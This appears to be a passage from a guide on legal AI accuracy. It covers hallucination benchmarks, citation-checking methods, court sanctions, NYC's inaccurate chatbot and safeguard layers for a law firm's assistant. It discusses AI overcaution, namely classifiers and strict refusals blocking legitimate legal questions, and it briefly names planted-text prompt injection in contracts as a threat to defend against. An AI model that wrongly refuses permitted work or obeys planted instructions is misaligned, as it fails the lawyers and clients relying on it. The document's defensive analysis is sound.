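In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined one search method of each kind with four models. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

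| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, embedding | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search and GPT-4 with embedding search, so a team should test the search method together with the model it plans to use. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims in each GDPR answer. Only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

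These error rates are approximate. A stricter measure counts only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the broader one. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, it is 16.6%, twice the broader figure, so the two measures can't be based on the same judgements.

### Tests of commercial research tools

Retrieval became a selling point soon after lawyers began citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed its tools avoided hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* points out that the providers had not offered hard evidence or precisely defined "hallucination". A link to a real case might satisfy such a promise even if the case does not support the statement it is cited for.

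*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, meaning the researchers committed to their method before collecting results. They tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three made fewer errors than GPT-4 on its own, but each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support its claim.

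These products are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates Lexis Protégé, released in January 2025, and a version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August. The answers, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, had already begun to change during the study.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a newer independent test, tested ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law in July 2025. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Lawyers working without generative AI answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. The products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT was as accurate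 as the legal products but scored six points lower on the quality of its sources.

The lawyers' lower score may partly reflect their shorter answers, which lost marks for missing details. The result is also weak evidence about the products in the Stanford test, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part in this comparison. The rules allowed companies to withdraw before publication, and vLex, another large provider, did so. The published scores therefore probably make the remaining products look better than they are.

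Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, so a law firm that wants to know whether its assistant picks the right one has to test that itself.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) warns that evaluations of legal AI are slow to appear and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks. A firm choosing a product could draw its own test questions from closed matters, where its lawyers already know the answers.

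### What citation lookup can show

A US case citation identifies where a case is published, so a fixed check can look it up. For example, "715 F.3d 975" means page 975 of volume 715 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers a program that checks citations against a set of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

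The legal research assistant could run this check on every draft:

1. Extract each citation, with its case name, page and any quoted words.
2. Look up the address in a database of decisions.
3. Compare the case name in the draft with the name in the database.
4. Search the decision for the quoted words.
5. Show the lawyer the result, next to the cited page.

Lawyers may change a letter in square brackets or cut words with an ellipsis, so the search for quotations has to allow for both.

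The table illustrates each result with an example. All are real errors except the last, which is invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected examples from court filings and models' drafts in *Who Checks the Citations?* Another comes from *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a lawyer who had filed AI-written briefs.

| Result | Example | What the lawyer learns |
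|---|---|---|
| No match | A litigant in Nevada cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which does not exist | The case may be invented, mistyped or missing from the database |
| The address belongs to another case | A draft gave 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* is at that address | The name or the address is wrong |
| The case matches but the quotation is missing | The *Farris* brief quoted *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d 975, for words that the decision does not contain | The quotation is false or inaccurate |
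| The case and the quotation both match | A memo quotes a court's summary of an argument that the court then rejected | The words are real, but they may not support the memo |

The check can't show whether a case supports an argument. In *Farris*, the brief also included the false claim that the court in *Washington* had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leadership role, when the court had upheld one. If the lawyer had left out the false quotations, the citation would have passed every step. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar problem in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*. After opponents pointed out fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the same false descriptions of the cases.

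A missing match doesn't prove that a case is invented either. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations for which CourtListener returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking citations as an agent, labelled 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 labelled 25.0%. The assistant should report "not found" separately from "found under another name", and try a second database before it deletes a citation.

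### Models that check whether a case supports a claim

A language model can read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on real citations, some of which he had altered. In some he substituted an unrelated case, and in others he kept the case and changed only the page. These are results for four of the models on legal briefs:

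| Model | Unrelated cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

The models often accepted a page because it covered the right topic, even when it did not support the claim. Asking them to check whether the cited page supported the claim caught more errors but also produced more false alarms. In a memo with 30 correct citations, Claude Opus 4.6 would wrongly flag one or two and Gemini 3.1 Pro three or four. A lawyer could reread that many in a few minutes.

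Verma's results for wrong pages don't measure how often a model would catch an error like the one in *Farris*. A wrong page is less serious than a false account of what a court decided, and some of the altered citations may still have been acceptable. Legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% of the time for briefs.

Liu and colleagues altered descriptions of what courts had held and tested whether models could catch the misrepresentations. GPT-5, as an agent that could search for cases, caught 83.2% of them. But only 40.8% of all its flags were correct, and that share would be lower in a careful lawyer's memo, where errors are rarer than in the test. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had a higher share of correct flags (76.1%) but found fewer of the errors overall (62.8%, compared with GPT-5's 84.4%).

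Incomplete access to the decisions also limited these agents. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, page numbers are available only in paid databases. The law firm already pays for such a database, so its assistant should check citations there.

Another error is citing a decision that has since been overturned. Detecting it requires a *citator*, a service that records how later courts have treated each case. A lookup will find the decision whether or not it is still valid, and a model can't detect the problem from the decision's text alone. Hicks reports that commercial citators require a paid subscription and that Free Law Project is building a free one.

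### How many false citations reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. His public database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

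The number of cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 with more than five weeks left. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Some of the latest drop may be temporary, since a court has to notice a false citation and write about it before the case can enter the database. The database generally leaves out mere allegations and is not meant to count every fake citation.

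Better models are only part of the explanation, because progress has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that rate, if errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and they cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

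Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that people also make many citation mistakes, so a few thousand citations invented by AI could be hard to see among them. The research assistant can flag every invalid citation without knowing where the error came from, although a court needs to know that before it punishes anyone.

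### Sanctions and lawyers' duties

The lawyer in *Farris* used CoCounsel, a product from the company behind Westlaw. A staff member uploaded court documents to it to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours. The court first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". In April 2026 the court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who handle discipline. His client, who was appealing a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

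The court held that citing real cases did not excuse him, and that lawyers must examine every citation even when a trusted company supplies the tool. It also found that relying on staff to supervise the AI's work did not meet his obligations. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that the court had recently sanctioned two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for more than 24 fake citations, as well as missing quotations and cases that did not support their claims. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a decision from another federal appeals court, and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish lawyers who fail to do so.

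The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, protect client information, check what they file, supervise their staff and charge reasonable fees. They also need a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that may learn from it. The opinion is guidance, and lawyers are bound by their state's rules.

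Some courts' rules require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A citation lookup can help confirm that an authority exists, but a person still has to read it to check that it is cited accurately.

### Products for the public

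A product for lawyers can give a tentative answer with cases on both sides, because a professional will decide what to do with it, while a member of the public may act on it directly. Laypeople's questions are also harder for a model. In Das and colleagues' test, questions written for legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written for citizens, and questions with false assumptions were especially risky. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a model is likely to accept a layperson's mistaken premise and build its answer on it.

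New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in autumn 2023 to explain local rules, gave wrong legal advice. When reporters tested it in 2024, it said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

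The city kept the chatbot online, improved some answers, appeared to narrow the permitted questions, and added a warning not to treat the responses as legal advice. Such a warning doesn't prevent wrong answers, and it leaves the checking to a shop owner who asked because they didn't know the rule. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the responsible commissioner on an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information: "That can't happen to government." Building the foundations of the city's chatbot reportedly cost nearly $600,000. A new mayor called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

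Several simple layers could have prevented these errors. Ordinary code could have looked up the minimum wage in a table that a city employee updates. City lawyers could have approved answers to the hundred most common questions and tested the chatbot on rephrased versions, including ones that assume something false, such as "How much of my staff's tips can I keep?"

A public product also has to avoid practising law without a licence. Definitions vary by state, but it is usually safer to provide general information, such as how much notice a landlord must give, than to advise someone on how the law applies to their situation, for example by telling a tenant to reject the landlord's settlement offer.

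A lawsuit may test how these rules apply to chatbots. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a disability case she had settled. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists three claims: interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. Nippon is seeking $10.3 million. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* also describes a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

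Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the problem in the Nippon case was design rather than hallucination, because OpenAI had not built the system to refuse such work. On this view, accurate citations and disclaimers would not have been enough. But strict refusals can also harm users. A tenant who asks about an eviction notice and is told only to consult a lawyer may miss the deadline to respond. A better service would explain the notice, then give the general deadline from an official source and the phone number of a legal aid office that can advise on the tenant's case.

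### Layers for the research assistant

The law firm's assistant serves only lawyers, so it can discuss a client's situation in detail. The table shows which layers to use for each of the six failures, and for planted text and false refusals from the original list.

| Failure | First layer | Second layer | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Retrieval from the firm's paid database | Citation lookup | False citations in finished drafts |
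| Real case that does not support the claim | An instruction to show a supporting passage for each claim | A different model as judge, then the lawyer | Unsupported claims in a sample that lawyers read |
| Changed law | A collection with current statutes and dates | A citator | Overturned cases cited in test memos |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A form in which the lawyer selects the court and date | Code that compares each cited court with the selection | Non-binding cases presented as binding |
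| Breach of confidence | Permissions that limit each search to files the lawyer may open | A check for other clients' names in the draft | Test searches that reveal another client's files |
| Personal advice to a layperson | Access for the firm's staff only | A lawyer's approval before anything goes to a client | Memos sent without approval |
| Planted text | A model that resists it | Code that removes hidden text from documents | Success of planted instructions in test contracts |
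| Refusing a harmless request | High thresholds for blocking | Ordinary search results when the model declines | Refusals of questions from real matters |

Permissions have to apply before the search, so that other clients' files never enter the prompt. The firm also needs an agreement with the model's developer on how long the developer keeps the firm's data and whether it trains on that data.

False refusals matter most in criminal law. A defence lawyer may need to ask how a poison works or how a client allegedly laundered money, and a classifier trained on the public's questions could block both. The firm can set a higher threshold for blocking than the pharmacy because it knows who its users are.

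The lawyer still has a duty to read every citation, but automatic checks can help them decide where to start. The assistant could list missing cases and quotations first, then passages flagged as doubtful by the judge model, and show each claim beside the page it cites. Reading all the citations in a memo with 30 of them would take an hour and a half at three minutes each.

The firm could block a memo from being exported until a named lawyer has opened every cited passage. Opening a passage doesn't prove the lawyer read it, so the firm should also measure this layer's miss rate. It could plant a few misdescribed cases in training memos that will never go to a court or client, and count how many its lawyers miss.
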